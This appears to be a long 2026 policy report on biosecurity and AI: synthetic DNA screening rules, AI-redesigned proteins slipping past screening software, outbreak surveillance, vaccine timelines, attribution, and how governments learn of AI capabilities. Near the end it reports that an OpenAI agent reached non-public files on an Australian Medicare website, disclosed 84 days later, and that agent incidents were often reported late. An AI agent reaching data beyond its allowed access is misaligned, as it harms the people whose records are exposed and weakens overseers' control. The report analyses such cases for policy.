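Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to a Chinese summary of a report in *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy and expects it to make misuse harder. NTI calls the system "workable". Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, described it as a big step towards its own 2030 goals.

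All of them also see gaps, the largest being that private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen orders. The policy encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to bring this about. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, because running two separate processes is inconvenient. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and a person trying to avoid checks would prefer these suppliers. Esvelt hopes the policy will push the industry to screen every customer, making it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous DNA.

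Gronvall points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, although many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. A laboratory with a working machine has little reason to replace it with one that can block its orders. This gap should shrink as old machines wear out, but nobody has set a deadline for closing it.

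The 50-nucleotide threshold is a compromise between catching dangerous orders and limiting false alarms. Laboratories order many very short pieces for routine tests, and short sequences are more likely to occur in both harmless and dangerous organisms, so screening everything would flag many harmless orders. Esvelt warns that someone could split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, none of which would see enough of it to raise an alarm. Monrad and colleagues (2026) agree in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Sentinel Bio's account of its plans, that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. They want screening of shorter fragments and better security for benchtop machines. They also report that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on benchtop security full-time.

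The policy also requires NIST to write the standards, verify the screeners, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test whether suppliers can be fooled. The whole policy is due to take effect within 340 days. NTI notes that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Congress had not passed a 2027 budget when the White House issued the policy. Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time. If NIST has verified too few screeners by October 2027, officials will probably delay the rule, because enforcing it would leave laboratories with hardly anyone to buy from.

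Universities will also have to do more, and Esvelt expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for their biosafety officers. Because this is executive policy, a future president can rewrite it without Congress's approval, as happened to the 2024 framework.

The critics argue convincingly that the policy is incomplete, but their case that it will achieve little is weaker. Federally funded laboratories are valuable customers, and a supplier that builds a verified process for them can extend it to other customers at little extra cost. The first real evidence will come from NIST's mock attacks, if NIST publishes the results.

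### When AI redesigns a protein

Genes carry instructions for making proteins, and many toxins are proteins. AI tools can redesign a protein, and software that checks for similarity to known threats may miss the new version. In October 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that they had tested this on the screening software DNA suppliers use.

The researchers ran the tests entirely on computers. Some AI-redesigned protein sequences passed the screening software, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers found a real gap but did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Redesigning a protein can easily ruin it, and only laboratory work can show whether a particular version still works. The share of designs that pass the screening is therefore a poor estimate of the share that could hurt someone.

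The companies that make the screening software released fixes before the study appeared, so suppliers that installed them promptly had repaired their systems by the time it was published. Early access to AI models gave defenders the same advantage against the PHP flaws. The government's safeguard is much slower. NIST's checks on screeners become fully binding in October 2027, two years after the study, and until then nobody has to prove that they installed the fix.

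A year after the repair, Monrad and colleagues wrote that AI agents' growing abilities meant many screening protocols might be inadequate without further patches. Screening software therefore needs continual updates, as antivirus software does, and someone has to pay for them and check that suppliers use them. NSTM-6 partly meets this need by making NIST responsible for the algorithm and for repeated tests. However, officials need to review the policy itself only once every four years. That leaves the yearly work of keeping up with AI to NIST, whose funding is uncertain.

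The move from screening for resemblance to screening for function should also help, because a redesigned toxin can be dangerous even if its sequence looks unfamiliar. But function is much harder to screen for. Software can measure how closely two sequences match, whereas predicting what an unfamiliar protein does often requires another AI model, which can also be wrong. A supplier that gets many false alarms will have to hire more reviewers or start ignoring alarms.

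### Two bills that would cover every customer

Only Congress can extend mandatory screening to the whole American market. On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill would also create a testing ground for biosecurity tools at NIST and order a review of overlapping federal powers.

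The bill has bipartisan support. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, names the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as a sponsor and says the bill would cover every supplier selling to customers in the United States. Audits and mock attacks would check whether suppliers comply. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, which was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

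NTI reports that major American synthesis companies support a screening law that covers the whole market. They already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't. In an open letter published on 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening and record-keeping. GEN reproduced the letter in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

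This agreement has not yet produced a law. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again. NTI wants them to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Commerce would then have a year from enactment to write binding rules, and would review them every two years. If Congress passed such a law at the end of March 2027 and Commerce met its deadline, the rules would arrive by the end of March 2028, about 26 years after the poliovirus experiment. If Commerce missed its deadline by as much as the White House did, they would arrive in mid-2029.

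*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists some of the risks to regulation: Congress may stay deadlocked, rules may become outdated as the technology changes, and companies that help write the rules may shape them to suit themselves. The last risk matters here because the established suppliers are so supportive of regulation. A rule that requires costly procedures could protect them from new competitors as well as protect the public from dangerous orders.

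### A patchwork abroad

DNA is easy to post, so a buyer can look for a supplier in another country. Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and users on 8 October 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. That was 14 years after the first American guidance. An international standard for making synthetic genes, published in March 2024, gives countries a common text to build on.

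Britain has since put money into a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab may produce better screening tools, but it does not require DNA suppliers to use them.

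The European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) lists them with the United States and Britain as examples of places where screening has become central to biosecurity policy. Elsewhere, especially in low- and middle-income countries, many suppliers have no explicit duty to screen. The paper does not include China among its examples.

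Hopkins thinks American buying power could partly substitute for a treaty. A foreign company, such as a Chinese or European exporter, will need to meet American standards to sell to federally funded American laboratories, and may then find it simplest to screen all its orders. But American demand gives companies that sell only in their own countries no reason to screen, so Gronvall's complaint that the policy applies only within the United States still applies to those sales.

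By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and caught nine in ten dangerous orders, a dangerous order placed with a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). But a person who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from one of them and avoid detection. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants companies and governments to avoid revealing which suppliers might let an order through. That is hard to reconcile with the public list of approved suppliers that NSTM-6 needs so that honest buyers can follow the rules.

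### What screening cannot stop

Screening reduces the advantage that DNA synthesis gives an attacker, but even perfect screening would leave other routes to a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence. Someone might also steal a live sample or collect one from nature, as was possible before synthesis.

Monrad and colleagues are therefore starting a second programme on other parts of the supply chain: live pathogens, plasmids (ready-made pieces of DNA), and laboratories that do experiments for paying customers. Automated laboratories belong on that list because they may reduce the need for practical skill. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422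 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and making a harmless protein is much easier than making a virus. A laboratory that takes orders over the internet could check its orders, as DNA suppliers do.

RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar conclusion in a nine-layer strategy published in August 2026, warning that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon. The layers include restricting access to capable AI models, screening synthetic DNA and other materials an attacker needs, detecting misuse, and deterring or responding to attacks. DNA screening is a backup if an AI developer has already blocked a dangerous request, but it may be the first serious check if the attacker used an open-weight model with no safeguards.

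Multiple safeguards add the most protection when they fail for different reasons. If each of two checks misses one attempt in five, and their failures are unrelated, both miss only one in 25. But if the same trick defeats both, the second check adds no protection against it. An AI model's refusals and a DNA supplier's customer check work well together because they have little in common. Two screening programs that rely on the same list of known pathogens work less well together, because a sequence missing from the list would pass both.

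Gronvall would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparation and other defences that work whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. These would still help if someone made a pathogen without ordering any DNA. But they cost far more than checking orders, and they begin to work only after people are ill.

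## Would governments detect and contain an engineered outbreak in time?

DNA screening can fail, and some ways of obtaining a pathogen bypass it, so governments need to detect outbreaks early and limit the harm. American health officials can sometimes find a known virus in sewage before any doctor diagnoses it. American and British systems are much worse at detecting a pathogen that nobody expects. The fastest vaccine ever made for a new disease took 326 days. Britain is expanding its defences from a small base, while the United States has cut several programmes it built during the COVID-19 pandemic.

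### From the first patient to a vaccine

Suppose someone releases an engineered virus at a busy railway station. The first people to fall ill have a fever and a cough, and most stay at home. One gets much worse, and a hospital doctor sends a sample to a laboratory, which eventually identifies the virus. Health officials then warn hospitals and the public, isolate patients and trace their contacts. Companies produce a test, doctors try existing drugs, and researchers start on a vaccine. Companies and researchers need the virus's genetic code to design the test and the vaccine, but masks and isolation can begin as soon as doctors suspect an infection.

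The outbreak grows during every delay:

cases = starting cases × 2^(days ÷ doubling time)

If cases double every four days, ten cases become 320 in twenty days, and the number of contacts to trace grows with them. In a 2025 measles outbreak in Colorado, officials traced 225 contacts of the first two patients, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. At that rate, ten patients would have about 1,100 contacts and 320 patients would have about 36,000, probably more than most local health departments could trace.

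If cases double every eight days instead, the same delay multiplies them by less than six. Growth also slows once people become immune or avoid one another, but few people may be immune to a new virus at the start.

### How an outbreak comes to light

Governments rely first on doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases. This works best when the illness is severe and unusual. If it looks like flu, a doctor has little reason to order an uncommon test, and a standard test finds only the pathogens it was made for.

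Wastewater testing can detect infections in people who never see a doctor, because many viruses pass into sewage. Laboratories usually look for them with PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to detect. In Colorado, sewage tested positive for measles about a week before doctors confirmed the first two cases. In Oregon, researchers tested stored samples after an outbreak and found measles from about ten weeks before the first reported case. Nobody was testing those samples for measles when they were collected, so the Oregon result shows only that earlier detection was possible.

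Cases that doubled every four days would multiply about 185,000-fold in ten weeks. The Oregon outbreak stopped at 30 known cases, probably because most people nearby were already immune to measles. Officials would have much less time to begin responding to a new virus.

PCR is fast and sensitive, but a laboratory must know in advance which sequence to look for. A test can miss even a known virus if the virus's genes differ from that sequence. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* describes a measles type that American wastewater tests missed, although it caused about 5 to 10% of the country's measles cases in 2025. Officials later released a modified procedure that detects it better. Someone who altered a virus could also make tests miss it, by accident or on purpose.

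Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. It costs more than testing for specific pathogens and typically takes at least several days, according to *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026). Sewage is especially difficult to analyze because it is full of genetic material from people and harmless bacteria. The method can also capture human DNA, which raises privacy concerns. Hybrid capture is a compromise that uses molecular probes to pull out material from a long list of known pathogens, but it can still miss a pathogen that isn't on the list.

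AI may help sort through metagenomic data for signs of a threat. In September 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security launched a competition for algorithms that do this, with up to $999,990 in prizes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments*. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A useful system would also need to produce few false alarms.

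### The American network loses money

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, has run a national wastewater network since 2020. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network cost more than $500 million between 2021 and 2024, and estimates that such a network could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19.

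From 2020 to 2025, the CDC spent about $360 million a year, or a little over $1 per American, on all its genomic surveillance, including wastewater and airport testing. If the $1,500 estimate is roughly right, the spending would be worthwhile even if such a pandemic came only once in several centuries. But the benefit depends on officials acting on the warnings.

Funding for this work fell to $155 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $70 million for 2027, Adalja and colleagues report. In January 2026, the wastewater network faced a proposed cut in its own funding from about $125 million to $25 million. A budget law signed in February appeared to avert the immediate crisis, according to Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026). By April, scientific societies were asking Congress for at least $120 million and warning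 that the country could lose the system after 30 September, as described in the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Requests Funding Support NWSS in FY2027* (2026). In June, the network still had "a patchwork of funding" and no budget line of its own, said the society's Amalia Corby in The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026).

The cuts had barely reduced coverage by January 2026. The CDC supported about 1,500 sampling sites covering 45% of the population at its earlier level of funding, and in January the network still had more than 1,300 sites covering 147 million people, or about 43%. However, most state programmes depend entirely on federal money, so a cut as large as the one requested for 2027 would probably close many sites.

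The CDC's workforce also shrank by roughly 28% between late 2024 and May 2026, though its 2026 budget stayed at about $9.1 billion, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). In February, the administration planned to take back about $600 million in health grants from four Democratic-led states, including some money for outbreak response and data systems. It said the grants did not reflect its priorities, according to HealthDay's *Trump Pulls $600M in Public Health Funds From Four States* (2026).

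Some American detection programmes are growing. The CDC's airport programme, which tests volunteers arriving from abroad, has passed a million participants. It reported a new flu variant seven days before anyone else published its sequence, according to dpa-AFX's *1 Mln Air Travelers Participate In CDC Biosurveillance Program* (2026). The CDC says the 2027 budget request includes a "Biothreat Radar" with metagenomic testing at ports of entry. Homeland Security is testing about 16 detection technologies in New York's subway and considering sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle.

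| Programme | Coverage | Cost | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wastewater network | Over 1,300 sites, 147 million people | About $125 million a year | Measles a week before diagnosis in Colorado |
| US airport testing | Over 1 million volunteers since 2021 | Part of the CDC's $155 million | Flu variant 7 days before the next public report |
| Houston metagenomic wastewater testing | One city | As little as $500 a sample | Typically several days or more for this method |
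| UK hospital metagenomics | 18 hospital sites | No separate figure | Diagnosis in 7 hours on average |
| UK wastewater testing | 31 sites, 12 priority pathogens | No separate figure | No figure reported |

Broad detection might be cheap. At Houston's price of $500 a sample, testing 1,000 sewage systems twice a week would cost about $52 million a year. That is less than the $70 million requested for all genomic surveillance in 2027, but it would leave little for anything else. Other cities may also pay more than Houston. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal metagenomic system.

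Money alone would not get the results to the right people. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport data does not routinely reach the cities nearest the airports. If results take a week to reach a city's health department, a seven-day lead is of little use.

### Britain builds from a small base

British hospitals are testing metagenomic sequencing on patients with severe respiratory illness. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an annual progress report on its 2023 strategy, reports an average time to diagnosis of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Sequencing is this fast partly because a sample from one patient's airways is much easier to analyse than sewage. If cases double every four days, officials who respond two days sooner face about 30% fewer cases.

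This speed applies only after a patient reaches a participating hospital and someone orders the test. The government planned to expand from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30, but had 18 active sites by July 2026. Eight large hospital sites were sending data to a national platform. From October 2025 to March 2026, the platform found microbes that might explain the illness in over 90% of about 900 samples. Most were presumably ordinary winter infections, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would recognise an engineered virus.

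Britain published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, backed by about £1 billion. It has also built a laboratory that should be able to process 13,000 PCR samples in eight hours once fully commissioned. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise. The scenario used a fictional enterovirus instead of influenza, which had long been the focus of British plans. The government promised to publish the exercise's findings in winter 2026.

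In April 2026, a hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship *MV Hondius* in the South Atlantic tested how governments respond. Britain sent a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena, and military medics parachuted into Tristan da Cunha with supplies. This showed that agencies could work together quickly. But the virus was known and many of the people exposed were on a passenger list, which would not be true of an attack at a railway station.

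The UK government says it is on track to meet all its medium-term commitments by 2028, but this is its own assessment, and some of the largest projects, such as a new national laboratory at Harlow, are years from completion. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called the 2023 strategy world-leading but found that the first year of work went more slowly than expected. Yearly reports at least let outsiders check promises against results. The American analyst Mauroni, in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, says the US government is "remarkably bad" at producing them.

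### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The COVID-19 vaccines took more than three times as long, even though companies and regulators worked at record speed.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence is public | 0 |
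| 13 January | Moderna settles its vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials | 198 |
| 18 November | Pfizer announces final trial results | 312 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 326 |

On the goal's timetable, a vaccine would have been ready around 20 April 2020, when the world had recorded about 170,000 COVID-19 deaths. By 2 December the total was about 1.5 million. An earlier vaccine could not have prevented all the deaths between those dates, because factories would still have needed months to make enough doses.

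Design took only two of the 326 days, so an AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved at most two days. Most of the delay came from trials. AI could help more by designing vaccines before an outbreak. The UK government says a Cambridge team has developed a vaccine in the past year that was designed entirely by AI and is meant to protect against whole families of viruses, starting with coronaviruses. If such a vaccine had already passed early safety trials when a related virus appeared, researchers could skip months of work. Developing a vaccine against an engineered virus from a family nobody had prepared for would take longer.

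Even 100 days is too long to contain a fast outbreak with vaccines alone. At a four-day doubling time, cases would grow about 33 million-fold in that period if nothing slowed them. Masks, isolation, testing and closures have to slow the spread while people wait for a vaccine.

### The American retreat from mRNA

mRNA vaccines became the fastest proven option during the COVID-19 pandemic. They carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. To target a new virus, manufacturers change the instructions and keep most of the production process.

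On 5 August 2025, the US health department (HHS) announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against upper-airway infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that mutations could defeat them. HHS said it would support safer and broader vaccines instead. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, gave a different reason, saying much of the public no longer trusted mRNA vaccines.

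Critics replied that the country was giving up its fastest response to a new pandemic. They included the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm and Rick Bright, a former head of the office that ran the projects. Vaccine researchers also pointed to strong evidence that mRNA vaccines had prevented severe illness and death from COVID-19, even though their protection against infection faded.

Kennedy's point about mutations has some merit, but it applies to many other vaccines, and manufacturers can update mRNA vaccines quickly. The administration's preferred alternative uses whole, inactivated viruses. These expose the immune system to more parts of the virus, which might give broader protection, but manufacturers have to grow the virus in large quantities first. Public distrust is a more serious objection, because a vaccine protects few people if most refuse it. Still, distrust is a better reason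 to develop several kinds of vaccine than to stop funding the kind that is fastest to produce.

HHS let some late-stage contracts finish, private companies can still develop mRNA vaccines, and other funders have taken over part of the work. HHS cancelled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine in May 2025, but a large trial of an mRNA bird flu vaccine began in April 2026 with support from CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines. The trial aims to recruit about 4,000 adults, three-quarters of them in Britain. Moderna opened a research and manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire in September 2025. Development of mRNA vaccines therefore continues, but the United States may have less say over where the first doses are made and who gets them.

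### Stockpiles and people in charge

Protective equipment can help from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone knows which virus is spreading, but its value depends on having enough of it. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic.

The stockpile has a budget of about $1 billion a year. According to NACCHO, an association of local health departments, the 2027 request would cut this by about $62 million and end the Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals plan for emergencies together. Ending the hospital programme could be a larger loss than the stockpile cut, because stored masks are useful only if someone can get them to nurses. Britain still lists replenishing its stocks of protective equipment as a task for the coming year.

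The United States also has fewer people to lead a response. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but news organisations reported in 2025 that it had no staff. Gerald Parker, the White House's senior biosecurity official, resigned that July. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the Washington Post later reported that the administration's biodefence team had dwindled while officials were trying to prepare for new viruses. An outbreak would involve health agencies, the armed forces, border officials and foreign governments, so someone would need the authority to settle disputes within hours.

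### Did the best-prepared countries do best?

The United States looked much better prepared before COVID-19. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked it first of 195 countries, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain second. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. It covers areas including laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans. The United States later recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had very few in the pandemic's first two years.

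A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found that preparedness scores, including this index, had no clear relationship with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. But countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. The study could not show that trust caused the difference, though this is plausible because tracing and isolation depend on people's cooperation.

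The index's creators replied that it measures the tools a country has, and that leaders can fail to use them. They also noted that no country was rated fully prepared in the 2019 index, and that the United States scored poorly on access to healthcare and public confidence in government. This is a fair defence, but it makes the overall ranking less useful as a forecast.

Ledesma and colleagues, who included some of the index's creators, challenged the earlier findings in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They argued that poorly prepared countries had failed to count many of their COVID-19 deaths, and that wealthy countries had older populations, who were more likely to die. When their study used excess deaths (deaths above the number normally expected) and adjusted for age, countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates, although the United States still did much worse than its score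 suggested.

The two studies used different measures and both relied on estimates, so neither is conclusive. Preparedness may help on average without predicting how any one country will do. The American case is a reason to judge readiness for an engineered outbreak more by exercises and real responses than by lists of laboratories and plans.

### An agreement without its annex

In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which aims to improve how countries prevent and respond to pandemics. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, according to a WHO statement reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

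Under the annex, a country that found a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating companies would give WHO access to vaccines, drugs and tests, with a target of 20% of their production during a pandemic and at least half of that free.

Developed countries want researchers to have anonymous access to pathogen sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries worry that this would mean sharing their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. Open access let companies start designing COVID-19 vaccines within days, but a country that expects nothing in return has less reason to share the next sequence promptly.

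Negotiators missed their original May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). In October, they still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The United States, one of the largest vaccine producers, left WHO in January 2026 and so may stay outside the arrangement.

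Older international rules already require most countries to report serious outbreaks. On 17 May 2026, WHO declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda without the new agreement. The agreement's missing annex therefore matters less for raising the alarm than for deciding who gets vaccines afterwards.

### Finding out who did it

Masks, contact tracing, tests and vaccines work the same way whether a virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker. But an attacker might release a virus in several cities at once, choose a strain that resists stockpiled drugs, or attack again. Police and intelligence agencies would need to join the response early, and medical samples might become evidence in court.

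Attribution means working out where a pathogen came from and who was responsible. Scientists look for signs of genetic engineering and compare the pathogen with known laboratory strains, while investigators check purchases, travel and messages. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI publicly identified its suspect seven years later, and a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

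Attribution methods have improved since then, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group of former senior officials, says the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is behind the next attack. It also warns that AI could design pathogens that existing methods cannot trace. The commission's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls for more investment in AI tools for attribution, surveillance, diagnosis and treatments.

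Britain has commissioned £1.5 million of research in this field, which has improved its ability to tell whether an organism was grown in a laboratory. It has run a first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering and drafted rules for handling evidence, but does not expect its network of forensic laboratories to reach initial operating capability until 2027. Britain and four other European countries also concluded that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine. That case involved one victim and an obvious suspect, whereas a contagious virus could spread through several countries before anyone noticed it, leaving investigators unsure where to start.

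Doctors can treat patients without knowing who caused an outbreak. Slow attribution mainly weakens deterrence, because an attacker who expects to stay unidentified for years has less reason to fear punishment. It could also be dangerous if a government under pressure wrongly blamed another country for a natural outbreak.

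## Do governments learn of new AI capabilities and incidents in time to act?

An AI developer is usually the first to see what a new model can do, and sometimes the only one who can tell that its system has caused trouble elsewhere. Governments therefore depend on developers for much of their warning. In 2026, British testers measured the year's first big jump in hacking ability within weeks of its announcement. Governments heard about incidents more slowly. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia that one of its agents had reached non-public files on a Medicare website, and the company apparently did not notice the access for more than half of that time.

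Officials can test a model themselves before its release, which gives the earliest warning of a capability but can't reveal an accident that happens later inside the company. The developer can also report its findings, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Otherwise officials depend on leaks, outside researchers or victims. CNA reports that AI companies disclosed a series of incidents involving their agents in 2026, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

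### Two testing institutes

Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first global summit on AI safety. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The Trump administration renamed CAISI again in autumn 2026, to CAISSI, adding "Super Intelligence" to its name.

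| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Roughly $60–80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | A small team |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Publishes test results | Yes | Stopped in June 2026 |

The figure for the British budget is a rough conversion. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the budget at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. CAISI's budget is clearer, and it has not grown in three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bipartisan House bill would double it to $20 million. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

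The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that CAISI's agreements with developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But no company has to give CAISI a model, and nobody has to act on the results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only a rough measure, since CAISI may report its findings privately. Transformer also says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

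CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information.

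The move may get CAISI's testers a faster hearing from the president's advisers, and perhaps more money. But critics told the Associated Press that politics could alter or mute the testers' findings. Because CAISI no longer publishes its reports, outsiders would struggle to notice if that happened. State governments, hospitals and foreign allies also lose a free source of warnings.

### From the Mythos test to a presidential order

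In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's mock company network in a test. The US government responded with a presidential order eight weeks after the model was announced.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 27 April to 1 May | The White House cyber office meets technology companies and trade groups | 20–24 |
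| 14 May | Pentagon and White House officials discuss Mythos in public | 37 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order | 56 |
| 10 June | CISA issues its new patching directive | 64 |
| 1 August | Officials finish a framework for testing models | 116 |
| 4 August | Officials brief AI companies on it | 119 |

At the late April meetings, officials discussed security concerns about Mythos and similar models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). At the event on 14 May, a Pentagon official called Mythos a "watershed moment". A White House budget official said the government was still working out what such models would mean, MeriTalk reports. The June order then directed CISA to include the most capable models, where appropriate, in the help it offers local governments and utilities.

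Nobody can say how much AISI's test contributed to this. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) presents the order as a response to Mythos, but American officials had also heard directly from Anthropic. An independent result probably mattered most to people who suspected the company of exaggerating. AISI can reach British organisations more directly through the National Cyber Security Centre, as the Zero Energy warning showed in December.

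Eight weeks is fast for a government that had opposed AI regulation, but companies did not wait for the government to act. Anthropic widened access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

### A framework that few people can read

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary testing system. It works in stages:

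1. Agencies write a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability.
2. A developer asks the government to assess a model it is building.
3. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government can choose together which partners get it early.

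An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days instead of 30. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying a release. The shorter period is worse for defenders, because the median time to repair known exploited flaws in 2025 was 43 days. Developers that release a model in stages give the public more time.

The order is also narrower than CAISI's agreements. Its tests measure hacking ability, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. Sacks said the system is meant for models that bring a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, not for small updates. But small updates can matter too, as the newer version of Mythos Preview showed in May.

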